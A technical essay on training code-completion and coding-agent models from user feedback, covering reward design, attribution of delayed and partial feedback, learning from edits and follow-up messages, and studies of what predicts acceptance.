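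Even this reward is too high when the user accepts a suggestion and then deletes it. In the example with 2 seconds of checking, a user who accepts, spends 3 seconds deleting the text and then writes the code by hand has lost 5 seconds. On the same scale as before, that is a reward of −0.625, much worse than a plain reject. But a penalty like this would also apply to suggestions that were useful as templates before the user rewrote them.

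For jumps, the reward has to include the reward from follow-up suggestions. In the earlier example, developers accept the suggestion to rename a parameter 30% of the time, and accepting it leads to a follow-up that they accept 90% of the time. With τ at 25%, the rename alone is worth 0.05, less than the 0.15 for a suggestion that finishes the current line and has a 40% chance of acceptance. Counting the follow-up raises the rename's value to 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.245. The policy can then show some suggestions below the 25% threshold, because an opening suggestion with such a follow-up needs only a 15% chance of acceptance.

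But counting follow-ups also rewards the earlier trick of splitting a suggestion. A two-line suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.05 when shown whole. Showing it one line at a time raises this to 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.275 if users who accept the first line always accept the second. One remedy is to reward the amount of text accepted and subtract a fixed penalty for each display. With a reward of 0.5 per accepted line and a penalty of 0.25 per display, the expected reward is still 0.05 for the whole suggestion but falls to −0.025 for the split version.

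Long jumps need more caution than suggestions at the cursor. According to Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, an unnecessary jump interrupts developers and makes them less likely to trust the next suggestion. Their team at Microsoft trained a separate model to predict where the next edit belongs. The first version jumped too readily because its training data had far fewer examples of staying put than of jumping. After rebalancing the data, the team added reinforcement learning that rewarded predictions for how closely they matched where the developer's cursor eventually went, and penalized unnecessary or badly timed jumps. This reward is based on what the developer did later, so it doesn't require anyone to accept or reject the jump.

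When later rewards count, making no suggestion may be worth more than 0. Chitnis and colleagues consider someone who has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". One more letter will show which word they want, but leave only one letter to save. With the initial reading penalties, guessing now is worth 1.14 and waiting 0.81. If the reading penalty is 0.4 per character, guessing is worth 0.33 and waiting 0.48, so the policy should wait. A policy that considered only the immediate reward would still guess. In a larger calculation with 500 common words, the two kinds of policy disagreed in at most about 2% of situations.

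### Live outcomes, predictions and graders

All these formulas take an outcome as input. Cursor gets the outcome directly from the user. Other companies train a model to predict how users will respond, or have another model grade the suggestion.

The best reason to use live outcomes is that they remain valid as the policy changes. Each new checkpoint gets real responses to its own suggestions, including kinds that no earlier model made. Jain adds that training the Tab model itself uses what it has already learned about code, whereas a separate filter would only hide its bad suggestions. The drawback is that single outcomes are noisy. If a suggestion has a 30% chance of acceptance and τ is 25%, its average reward is 0.05, but the standard deviation of a single outcome is 0.46. It takes about 340 displays of similar suggestions before the average is two standard errors above zero.

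When users respond only rarely, this becomes impractical. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta dealt with the problem in its Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. Han and colleagues chose this signal because hearts are clearly positive, numerous enough to use, and correlated with users coming back. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that winning more hearts makes people return.

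Meta then trained a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the probability that a message would receive a heart. The training set had one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Meta raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. The researchers started from Llama 3 8B, a small language model, and replaced its output layer with one that produces a single probability. Training penalized the model for giving a low probability to responses that received hearts or a high probability to those that didn't.

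Raising the share of hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10% gives the model more positive examples, but it also makes the model's predicted probabilities too high. The baseline chatbot's answers averaged a score of 0.022 on a fixed set of prompts, about twenty times the real rate of hearts. Meta uses the scores to rank answers, so the inflation does no harm. A company that compared the scores with a threshold like τ would first have to correct them.

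Given one response with a heart and one without, P[Love] gave the first a higher score 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions on them. None of the ten had been trained directly to get hearts, so the correlation may not hold for a policy trained on P[Love].

Han and colleagues also tested whether labels from unrelated conversations can teach a model to compare two answers to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of paired answers, threw away one answer from each pair, and trained a model on the remaining answers. That model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a model trained on complete pairs.

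The strongest argument for a predictor is that it turns rare feedback into a score for every response. During training, Meta's policy wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest. P[Love] was one of three reward models, and the other two scored helpfulness and safety. Code assistants have used predictors for similar reasons. Dong (2024) reported in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* that Augment's reward model got 100 times more data from developers' ordinary editing than it would have from valid comparisons between answers.

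An acceptance predictor can also work as a filter, and changing its threshold doesn't require retraining the policy. Mozannar and colleagues built a filter with two stages. The first uses only the code and can withhold a suggestion before the large model generates it. On recorded Copilot sessions, the filter could have hidden 25% of suggestions. Users had rejected about 95% of those, and many would never have been generated.

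GitHub trains its next edit model with rewards from a grader instead of the user's response. It first trained the model on examples of real edits, which taught it what good suggestions look like but not what makes a suggestion bad. The engineers then added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading each proposed edit against written criteria. They update the criteria when they notice new kinds of unhelpful edit, and the grader also assesses whether the change is easy to read on screen. Grading doesn't depend on what the developer did next, so GitHub can train on code with no recorded correct edit.

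Snowflake also uses a language model as a judge, along with fixed checks for invented names, unnecessary text and withholding completions too often. The judge assesses whether a completion is valid, makes sense, fits the text on both sides of the cursor and matches the edit the user intended. Snowflake reconstructs the intended edit from queries its own employees later ran, so it needs no customer data. An alternative reward, SQL-BLEU, measures how closely a completion resembles the reconstructed text. It takes less compute, but it gives too low a score to completions that differ from that text but would have worked equally well.

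Training with the judge raised the share of suggestions rated fully useful from 31.8% to 36.1%, while training the same starting model with SQL-BLEU raised it to 33.1%. The test somewhat favours the judge, because a language model with the same definition of usefulness also did the rating. Using a grader still requires choosing a threshold. In an early experiment, Snowflake put so much weight on precision that the model made no suggestion for most prompts.

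The main case for a grader is that it evaluates the suggestion itself, while a reject may only mean the user was busy. Snowflake found that a meaningful share of dismissed suggestions matched the query the user eventually ran. A live reward would have penalized those suggestions. But a grader can only apply the criteria its designers thought of, and it can't detect when a correct suggestion came at a bad moment.

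Traffic volume may determine which option many companies choose. Snowflake's feature handles up to 2 million requests a day, at most 0.5% of Tab's traffic. Snowflake would need about two weeks to receive as many requests as Cursor does during one round of live training.

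## Deciding which output earned the reward

A reward is useful only if the user's response is assigned to the output that caused it, a step called attribution. This is mostly a matter of keeping records when a developer accepts a completion two seconds after it appears. It is much harder when an agent works for an hour and the user replies "this isn't what I asked for", because it is unclear which part of the work the reply is about.

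### Where attribution goes wrong

A response has to reach the right checkpoint, the right request, the right turn in a conversation and, ideally, the right tokens.

Suppose checkpoint 41 proposes `sum(prices)` at 14:02:07, checkpoint 42 goes live a second later, and the developer accepts the suggestion at 14:02:09. If the log labels each event with the checkpoint running at that moment, the acceptance is wrongly attributed to checkpoint 42. This error affects few of Tab's records, because responses arrive within seconds, but it could affect many of Composer's. Jackson and colleagues say that users currently respond within an hour of an edit, and a new checkpoint can go out every five hours. If every response took the full hour, a fifth of them would arrive after the next checkpoint went live. Storing the checkpoint's identifier with the suggestion and copying it to the response prevents the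 error.

An editor can have several requests (calls to the model) open at once because each keystroke may trigger another. Suppose the editor sends one request when the developer types `total =` and another when they add a space. It shows `sum(prices)` from the first request, then replaces it with `sum(prices) / len(prices)` from the second, and the developer presses Tab. Code that matches the accept to the oldest open request rewards the wrong suggestion. To prevent this, each suggestion can carry an identifier that the editor sends back with the keypress. That still leaves open how to treat the replaced suggestion, since the developer may never have read it.

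A user's message can be about any earlier turn. Suppose an agent changes a configuration file in its second turn and writes a test in its fifth, and the user then says that the server no longer starts. A rule that assigns each message to the preceding turn would penalize the test instead of the configuration change.

A developer may reject a whole suggestion because of one wrong token. If the model writes `sum(price)` when the list is called `prices`, the developer rejects `sum(` too, although it was right.

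### Outcomes that arrive late

Advertisers have studied late responses for longer than anyone else, because people may buy a product weeks after clicking on an advertisement for it. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) introduced the standard model. Each click has a probability *p* of leading to a purchase eventually. If a purchase is coming, its delay is random and follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*, which means that the chance of it arriving in the next minute is the same however long one has already waited. The share of clicks with a recorded purchase after time *t* is then

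*p* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*m*))

The same formula applies to an agent's edits. Suppose developers eventually accept 30% of them, with a mean delay of one hour, and a rejection is recorded only as the absence of an accept. After an hour, the logged accept rate is 0.3 × 0.632 = 19%.

| Time since the edit | Accept rate in the log | Chance that a still unaccepted edit will be accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7% | 25% |
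| 1 hour | 19% | 14% |
| 3 hours | 29% | 2% |
| 5 hours | 30% | 0.3% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. After an hour, 11% of all edits have not been accepted yet but will be, and 70% never will be, so an edit still waiting at that point has an 11 / 81 = 14% chance of being accepted. Chapelle's method uses this kind of calculation to decide how strongly to treat a missing purchase as a real negative, since the purchase may still come. It trains a model of *p* and a model of the delay together, and engineers keep only the model of *p* after training.

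With the 25% threshold from the previous section, these edits have an average reward of 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. If the training code reads the log after an hour and counts every missing accept as a reject, their average reward appears to be 0.19 − 0.25 = −0.06, and training makes the edits less likely. One correction is to give each unaccepted edit its expected reward, which is 0.14 − 0.25 = −0.11 instead of −0.25. The average is then 0.19 × 0.75 − 0.81 × 0.11, which is 0.05 again. However, this correction requires good estimates of both *p* and the delay.

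Measuring accept rates too early underestimates them most for edits that people are slow to approve. For example, developers might accept small fixes and large restructurings equally often, 30% of the time, but take ten minutes on average to approve a small fix and three hours to approve a restructuring. After an hour, the log would show an accept rate of 30% for small fixes and 9% for restructurings. Training on these rates would move the agent towards small fixes only because people approve them faster.

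Delayed acceptances also make new checkpoints look worse than they are. Suppose a checkpoint has been live for one hour and its predecessor was live for the five hours before that. Both produce edits at a steady rate, and developers eventually accept 30% of each one's edits after a mean delay of an hour. The logged acceptance rate is now 11% for the new checkpoint and 28% for the old one. An engineer who compared these rates would roll back the new checkpoint even though it is just as good.

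If the reward depends on whether accepted text persists, the bias is in the opposite direction. Accepted text counts as kept until someone deletes it, so the newest accepts initially receive too much reward.

Waiting longer reduces all of these errors. With a mean delay of an hour, it takes three hours to see 95% of the accepts and 4.6 hours to see 99%. But a longer wait also means that the data comes from an older policy. Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, report that even a five-minute delay in updating Twitter's ad model could do a lot of damage, because campaigns and audiences change fast.

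Twitter's system therefore entered every advertisement into the training data as a negative straight away and added a positive copy if the user clicked later. If users click on 30% of advertisements, 100 displays produce 130 records, of which 30 (23%) are positive. Twitter's researchers tested several corrections for the surplus negatives. In live experiments, the best methods raised revenue per thousand requests by 55% compared with training on the uncorrected data. Chapelle's method did best on a public dataset with a simple linear model, but all the newly proposed corrections beat it on Twitter's own data with a neural network.

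It is also possible to wait a little and then correct. This is the approach of Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*. Applied to the agent with a one-hour wait, it would work like this:

1. Of 100 edits, 19 enter the data as positives and 81 as negatives.
2. Developers later accept 11 of the 81, and each of these enters again as a positive. There are now 111 records, 30 of them positive, or 27%.
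3. Each positive gets a weight of 1.11 and each negative a weight of 0.96, which brings the weighted share back to 30%.

Two classifiers, trained on older data whose outcomes are known, estimate the weights. Yang and colleagues point out that errors in these estimates can cause more bias when the true rate of positive outcomes is high. This matters here because developers accept suggestions far more often than people buy what they see advertised. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) adds a second copy of the true negatives as well as the positives, because copying only the positives changes the mix of contexts in the data.

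All of these methods require some information about the delays. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, note that real delays often follow a daily or other periodic pattern instead of an exponential curve, and that the shape differs from case to case. Their model learns the shape from the data, and it predicted purchases better than Chapelle's on a real dataset. A developer who leaves an agent running in the evening and reads the result the next morning would produce this kind of delay.

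The delays themselves may also change, which is a more serious difficulty for live training. According to *DT-GOL* (2026), methods that model the delay work less well when the data keep shifting. A company that deploys a new checkpoint every few hours is shifting its own data. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (2026) instead combines a model trained on outcomes collected over several days with one trained on immediate actions. The simplest safeguard is to wait the same length of time before using each record. This makes checkpoints comparable, although slow outcomes still count for too little.

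### One reward for many tokens

Even when a user's response reaches the right suggestion at the right time, the basic policy gradient gives every token the same reward, because it works with the sum of their log-probabilities. GRPO, which compares several answers to one prompt, also gives every token in an answer the same score (Kara and Ersoy, 2026, *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*).

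If a 20-token suggestion contains one wrong token, a rejection also makes the 19 good tokens less likely. Training can still work on average, because good tokens also appear in suggestions that users accept, but identifying the wrong token takes many more records.

Partial acceptance helps identify which part of the output earned the reward. Suppose the editor offers three lines, and the developer accepts the first, then dismisses the rest. One possible scheme treats each line as a separate decision, with a reward of 0.75 for line 1, −0.25 for line 2 and 0 for line 3, which the developer may not have considered. A token can influence only what comes after it, so it should get the reward for its own line and the lines that follow. The tokens in line 1 then get 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, those in line 2 get −0.25, and those in line 3 get 0. The scheme assumes that the developer stopped because line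 2 was wrong, but they may have needed only one line.

### What edits add

An edit is more informative still, because it contains the user's replacement. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that a single edit can be used in three ways. If the model wrote `sum(price)` and the developer changed it to `sum(prices)`, training can

- teach the model to write `sum(prices)` in that context, which is supervised fine-tuning;
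- treat `sum(prices)` as better than `sum(price)`, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other;
- treat the amount of editing as a cost and train the model to reduce it.

The preference method partly localizes credit by itself. It compares the log-probabilities of the two texts, so the terms for the shared beginning, `sum(`, cancel, and only the tokens from the first change onwards affect the update.

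The best method depends on how people edit. If users correct everything, their final text is a good example for the model to copy. If they fix only the worst problem, copying their text teaches the model to leave the other problems in, though the edited version is still better than the original. The cost method can need the least data when the cost is simple to predict, but Misra and colleagues analysed it only in theory.

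They tested the other methods on summaries and emails with a small Llama model. Another language model played a user with hidden style preferences. "Thorough" users edited for all their preferences, and "partial" users edited for only some at a time. The table shows how much editing the trained model's output still needed, relative to its length, so lower is better. The test user was always thorough.

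| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring the edited text (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

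Copying helped a lot with summaries when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. Combining the two methods worked far better than either alone on summaries, but no better than DPO on emails. The DPO figures may be less reliable, because those models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit and their output had to be trimmed.

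Unlike these simulated users, real people often edit a text because they know something the model couldn't have known. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 medical notes that an AI product had drafted from recorded consultations and clinicians had then edited. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support, such as a test result that nobody mentioned aloud. Treating such a change as a correction of the model's mistake is a separate kind of attribution error, because the change depends on information the model never saw. A model that learns to reproduce these edits learns to make up details such as test results.

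The real notes are private, so the researchers tested this on hospital discharge summaries that a language model had edited using details from clinicians' summaries. Training on all the edits brought three small models closer to the clinicians' versions but made them less faithful to the patient's records. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. The researchers then split each edit into the smallest changes with a single purpose, used a language model to identify the changes that the records didn't support, and undid those before training. This kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the models from inventing details. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and rated the untrained model's as better supported than those of the model trained on raw edits in eight cases. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the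 untrained one in nine.

The same problem arises with code. A developer may rename a function because of a decision made in a meeting, and a model that learns from the final file cannot distinguish this change from a correction.

### Learning from the next message

People who work with agents often say what was wrong with an output. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an agent on such replies while people use it. The system first appeared in March 2026 and is named after OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's computer.

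The system first sorts the agent's requests to the model into "main-line" turns, in which the agent answers the user or handles tool results, and "side" turns, which do auxiliary work such as organizing the agent's memory. Only main-line turns become training examples, so a complaint about an answer can't be attached to a memory update. Each request also carries a session identifier, which keeps different users' conversations separate.

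The next main-line request contains the reaction to the previous turn, either a message from the user or the output of a tool. A second model, the judge, reads the turn and the reaction and scores the turn +1 if it succeeded, −1 if it failed and 0 if the reaction is unclear. The judge can score a turn several times, with the majority deciding the reward, but the tests on command-line, coding and tool-calling agents used a single score. The judge runs on a separate server, so the user doesn't wait for it.

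A vote still gives every token in the turn the same reward. To assign credit more finely, the judge also checks whether the reaction contains a useful correction. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "avoid bold text and numbered lists". The system adds the hint to the original prompt and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token in the original answer. Suppose the marker that begins bold text had a probability of 0.5 without the hint and has 0.1 with it. The difference in log-probability is log(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.6, so training makes that token less likely in this context. A word whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 has a difference of +0.4, so training makes it more likely. The difference is near zero for words that the hint doesn't affect.

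These differences can be extreme, so the system limits them, to between −1 and 1 in the personal-agent tests. It also generates up to three hints and picks the one that changes the model's set of most likely tokens the least. It applies the comparison to the four most likely tokens at each position instead of only the one the model wrote. With only the written token, the agent needed 31 sessions on average to learn a user's preferences, compared with about 10 with all four.

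The users in these tests were simulated by a language model, Qwen3-32B, which played a student who didn't want homework answers to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's opening answer satisfied the user three times in a row. When all three users trained one shared model, this took 10.3 sessions with votes and hints together, 14.1 with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Hints alone were slower partly because many replies contain no correction. The Decoder (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents “simply by talking”*, reported a similar pattern on a different measure for the first version of the system. After eight training steps, the student's score had risen from 0.17 to 0.76 with both signals, but only to 0.25 with either one alone.

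Two tools that store notes about the user, without changing the model's weights, needed 14.5 and 14.9 sessions. When each user trained a separate model, the advantage over these tools disappeared (15.0 sessions against 15.1 for both). The preferences were also easy to detect, since grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long. The method can pick up a consistent, clearly stated preference, but these results are little evidence of how it handles people who change their minds or complain about something else.

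The attribution rule has weaknesses that a simulation like this would hardly reveal. It assigns each reaction to the turn before it, so the complaint about the server in the earlier example would still count against the test. Under the judge's instructions, any request for a change counts as negative feedback, even though people often ask for changes because a good draft gave them a better idea. And if a satisfied user closes the window without replying, the final answer gets no score from the user.

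Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a simpler version of the same idea, without a judge or hints. They put the user's next message directly into the prompt and compare the token probabilities with and without it. If *x* is the conversation so far, *o* the follow-up message and *yᵢ* the *i*-th token of the answer, the token's credit is

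log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) − log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, earlier tokens)

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With this objection in the prompt, the model assigns a higher probability to "YES" and a lower probability to the rest of the sentence, so the penalty falls on the extra words.

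Their main test used messages from real people. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, and WildFeedback is a subset chosen because users reacted to the answers. Of its roughly 20,000 conversations, 6,000 had no follow-up message and could not be used. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 examples. Training on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's win rate from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. Training on the same number of random WildChat conversations raised it to 50.7%, but lowered the score on a set of hard prompts, mostly in math and coding, from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts.

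These gains are modest for the larger model, but they can't come from imitating ChatGPT's answers, because training Qwen3-4B only to copy those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. The useful information must have come from the follow-up messages. Irrelevant follow-ups also did little harm in the examples the researchers inspected. If a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, every token of the email received close to zero credit.

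This experiment involved real users, unlike OpenClaw-RL's, but it wasn't online. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, and their token probabilities weren't available, so the researchers couldn't correct for the difference between those models and the ones they were training. They acknowledge that this biases the update. They too relied on simulation to test live adaptation to individual users.

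Both methods depend on the model's ability to identify which words a message is about, and the kind of feedback affects how well it does so. Kara and Ersoy tested this on mathematics problems with a small Qwen model. In one condition, they added a complete correct solution to the prompt. In another, they added a critique that repeated the model's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the faulty ones. The critique concentrated the penalty near the error. The correct solution lowered the credit of almost every token, even in right answers, because its wording was different. Average accuracy reached 35.8% with critiques, 30.6% with solutions and 19.7% with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only 30 test problems, and the researchers used the same problems to pick each method's best checkpoint. But the result suggests that a comment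 such as "you used the wrong list" may be better training material than a file the developer has rewritten in their own style.

Jackson and colleagues expect attribution to change as agents take on longer tasks. If users return only every few hours, their feedback will be rarer "but also crisper", because they will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That judgment will probably better reflect whether they got what they wanted, but it will be harder to trace to any one of several hundred steps. It would also arrive later. If feedback took four hours and Cursor still released a checkpoint every five hours, 80% of it would arrive after the next checkpoint had gone live, and some tasks would start under one checkpoint and finish under another.

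## What besides the suggestion predicts acceptance

When two developers see the same correct suggestion at the same point in a file, one may accept it while the other keeps typing. The difference may come from their habits, the project, what each was thinking about, or how the editor presented the suggestion. Researchers look for such factors by comparing accepted suggestions with rejected ones, or by training models to predict acceptance. Both methods find associations, but they don't show whether these factors also bias training.

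### The user's habits

Jiang and colleagues analysed about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company accepted or rejected over six months in 12 projects. They calculated 54 features for each suggestion. These covered the developer's recent history, the project's recent history, and the moment the suggestion appeared, including the suggestion itself.

They then compared accepted and rejected suggestions one feature at a time. A feature counted only if the difference was statistically significant and also reasonably large. They measured size with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted suggestion has a higher value than a randomly chosen rejected one, minus the chance that it has a lower value. The cutoff was 0.147, which means that, if there are no ties, one group has the higher value in at least 57% of pairs. Sixteen features met both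 criteria.

| | Differed between accepts and rejects | Did not differ |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's history | Past accept rate, number of past accepts, average length and generation time of suggestions, time between suggestions (all higher for accepts) | Number of past suggestions, amount of code written by hand, how much the developer edits accepted suggestions |
| Project's history | Past accept rate, number of past accepts, average generation time (all higher for accepts), amount of existing code before the cursor (lower) | Share of comments, average length of suggestions |
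| The moment | Editor version (older for accepts) | The suggestion's length, its similarity to the code before it, its generation time, the time of day, whether it was a working day |

Past acceptance by the developer and by the project distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones, but no measured property of the suggestion did. The suggestion's quality may still matter, because length and similarity to earlier code reveal little about whether a suggestion is right. Jiang and colleagues also point out that a log cannot show in advance whether the code matches what the developer intends.

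They then trained a small neural network on 12 of these features, meant as a filter to hide unwelcome suggestions. It learned from the earliest 80% of the logs and predicted the outcomes in the last 20% with 97.3% accuracy. This overstates how well the network predicts, because developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test, so a program that always predicted a reject would have scored about 90%. That program would also have beaten the company's existing filter, which scored 57.4%, and a general language model given the same features, which scored 86.4%. A second test with equal numbers of accepts and rejects is better evidence, since the network scored 92.2% where guessing would get 50%.

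Even this number is doubtful. None of the 12 features describes the suggestion, and for one developer in one project they change little from one suggestion to the next, so the network gives neighbouring suggestions nearly the same score. It can be right this often only if developers accept almost everything for some stretches and almost nothing for much longer ones. These developers may have worked that way, but the pattern could also be an artifact of the logs, for instance if some editor versions recorded accepts differently, or if a developer's "history" included the outcome the network had to predict. The paper describes the histories as covering seven days in one place and all of a developer's logs in another.

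The editor version makes the puzzle worse, because it was the most useful feature. Leaving it out lowered accuracy on the balanced test from 92.2% to 82.6%, whereas leaving out the developer's past accept rate lowered it by only 3.9 points. On the full test, the network without the version did no better than always predicting a reject. Older versions were associated with accepts, although the company confirmed that newer versions tended to have newer models. The company attributes this to programming libraries changing while the model's training data aged. That may be so, but the version number also tracks time, so anything else that changed during those six months, such as how often the editor offered a suggestion, would show up as an effect of the version.

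The study cannot establish why past acceptance predicts future acceptance. A developer with a high accept rate may press Tab readily, write routine code that any model can predict, or work in a language the model handles well. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show comparable suggestions to different people. The significance test also treats all 66,000 decisions as independent, but they come from 113 people, so the effective sample is smaller. The findings about projects rest on 12 projects.

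Accepted suggestions were not noticeably longer or slower to generate than rejected ones, but they tended to come from developers whose suggestions were longer and slower on average. Jiang and colleagues write that the accepted suggestions themselves were longer and slower, and infer that developers will wait for quality, which goes beyond their results. Suppose one developer has a slow connection and accepts half of all suggestions, while a colleague with a fast connection accepts a tenth. Most accepted suggestions then come from the developer with the slow connection, even if neither cares about speed. If the times also vary a lot from one suggestion to the next, the difference shows up in the developers' averages but hardly at all among individual suggestions.

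Habit seems to play a smaller role in the Copilot logs that Mozannar and colleagues used for their filter, which cover about 169,000 displayed suggestions. Their best model predicted 81.1% of outcomes correctly, but always predicting a reject would have scored 78.9%. Because accuracy is so uninformative when most outcomes are the same, they also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen accepted suggestion higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a model scores two accepted suggestions at 0.7 and 0.3 and two rejected ones at 0.5 and 0.2, it ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

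The model's AUC was 0.780 with all features and 0.631 without those of the suggestion, when it used only the surrounding code and the recent session (such as the user's last five actions). The circumstances alone therefore predict acceptance better than chance, but not nearly as well as they seem to in Jiang and colleagues' data. Adding the programmer's identity and training on that person's other sessions raised the full model's AUC only to 0.795, probably because the last few actions already reflect much of a person's habits.

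The two studies also disagree about whether features of the suggestion predict acceptance. In the Copilot data, the model relied most often on the suggestion's length and Copilot's confidence in it, and these two features alone gave an AUC of 0.71. Jiang and colleagues found that length made no difference. They had no measure of confidence, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Accept rates vary a lot from person to person. In the laboratory study of 21 programmers by Mozannar and colleagues, they ranged from 14% to 61%, though participants worked on different tasks. Participants with more than six years of professional experience accepted 30% of suggestions on average, and the others accepted 38%. Those who had used Copilot before accepted 38%, compared with 29% for newcomers. With only ten or eleven people in each group, both group differences could easily be due to chance.

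### The project and the moment

Copilot users accept more at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues looked at four weeks of data from the United States in early 2022 and found three periods with different accept rates:

| Period (Pacific time) | Accept rate |
|---|---|
| Saturday and Sunday | 23.5% |
| Weekdays, 4 pm to 7 am | 23% |
| Weekdays, 7 am to 4 pm | 21.2% |

The time at which a suggestion appears has little effect of its own on whether users accept it. A regression separated the effects of what sort of user someone is, what time it is, and whether that time is usual for them. Weekdays lowered the accept rate by 0.4 percentage points and working hours had no detectable effect, which is evidence against the idea that people accept more outside working hours because they are more relaxed and less strict. But users who coded mostly on weekdays accepted less overall, by about 3.5 points between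 the two extremes, and everyone accepted more at the times when they normally worked.

According to the regression, someone who does 90% of their coding on weekdays has an accept rate about 1.3 points higher on weekdays than at weekends, while someone who does 90% of it at weekends has a rate about 2.1 points lower on weekdays. The average accept rate is higher at weekends because different people are coding then, probably on different things. The researchers mention personal projects, for which suggestions may be easier to make. It is unclear why people accept suggestions less often at times when they rarely code. Someone who opens the editor on a rare Sunday may be dealing with an emergency, where a typical suggestion is less likely to fit.

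Jiang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since neither the hour nor the working day distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones in their data. A rise in the accept rate every Saturday would reflect a change of users rather than the model doing better at weekends.

The programming language may also matter, since Ziegler and colleagues report higher accept rates for JavaScript and Python than for TypeScript. They suggest that a language model has more to add in JavaScript and Python because conventional completion tools are weaker in these languages, where programmers need not declare what type of data a variable holds. They did not test this explanation, and Python programmers may differ from TypeScript programmers in other ways.

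The amount of existing code is harder to interpret. Accepts came from projects in which developers typically had less code before the cursor, but the accepted suggestions themselves did not have less code before them. The difference therefore seems to be between the 12 projects rather than between early and late moments in a file. This counts against the explanation Jiang and colleagues suspect, that people welcome help when they are starting a new file or feature.

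### The user's state of mind

A log records what the user did but not what they were thinking about. To measure how much this missing information would improve predictions of acceptance, Mozannar and colleagues used the 1,096 suggestions from their laboratory study, for which participants had labelled their own state. They trained a model on 20 of the programmers, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each person. The model predicted 61.9% of outcomes correctly from ordinary log data alone, and 83.6% when the programmer's state was added.

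The gain is large, but it started from a poor baseline. These programmers accepted 34% of suggestions, so always predicting a rejection would have been right about 66% of the time. With data from so few people, the ordinary log did not help predict acceptance.

Some of the gain is also circular, because participants chose the labels after the recording had shown them whether they pressed Tab. One label was for accepting a suggestion now and checking it later, which nearly implies acceptance, and programmers accepted 98% of the suggestions with that label. The experiment shows that the labels and decisions are associated, but not that an editor with information about the programmer's state could have predicted the decision beforehand.

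What the programmer was doing *just before* the suggestion appeared is better evidence, because that activity came before the decision. Mozannar and colleagues report these accept rates, with standard errors of 3 to 7 percentage points:

| Activity just before the suggestion appeared | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a suggestion | 58% |
| Checking an earlier suggestion | 56% |
| Writing new code | 31% |
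| Thinking about what to write | 27% |
| Editing the last accepted suggestion | 23% |
| Writing a comment or code to prompt Copilot | 22% |
| Editing their own code | 17% |

People waiting for a suggestion accept it more than three times as often as people repairing their own code. Part of this difference must come from better suggestions, since people who wait have often just written a clear prompt. But it also fits the idea that people are unlikely to accept a suggestion that interrupts them, whatever it contains.

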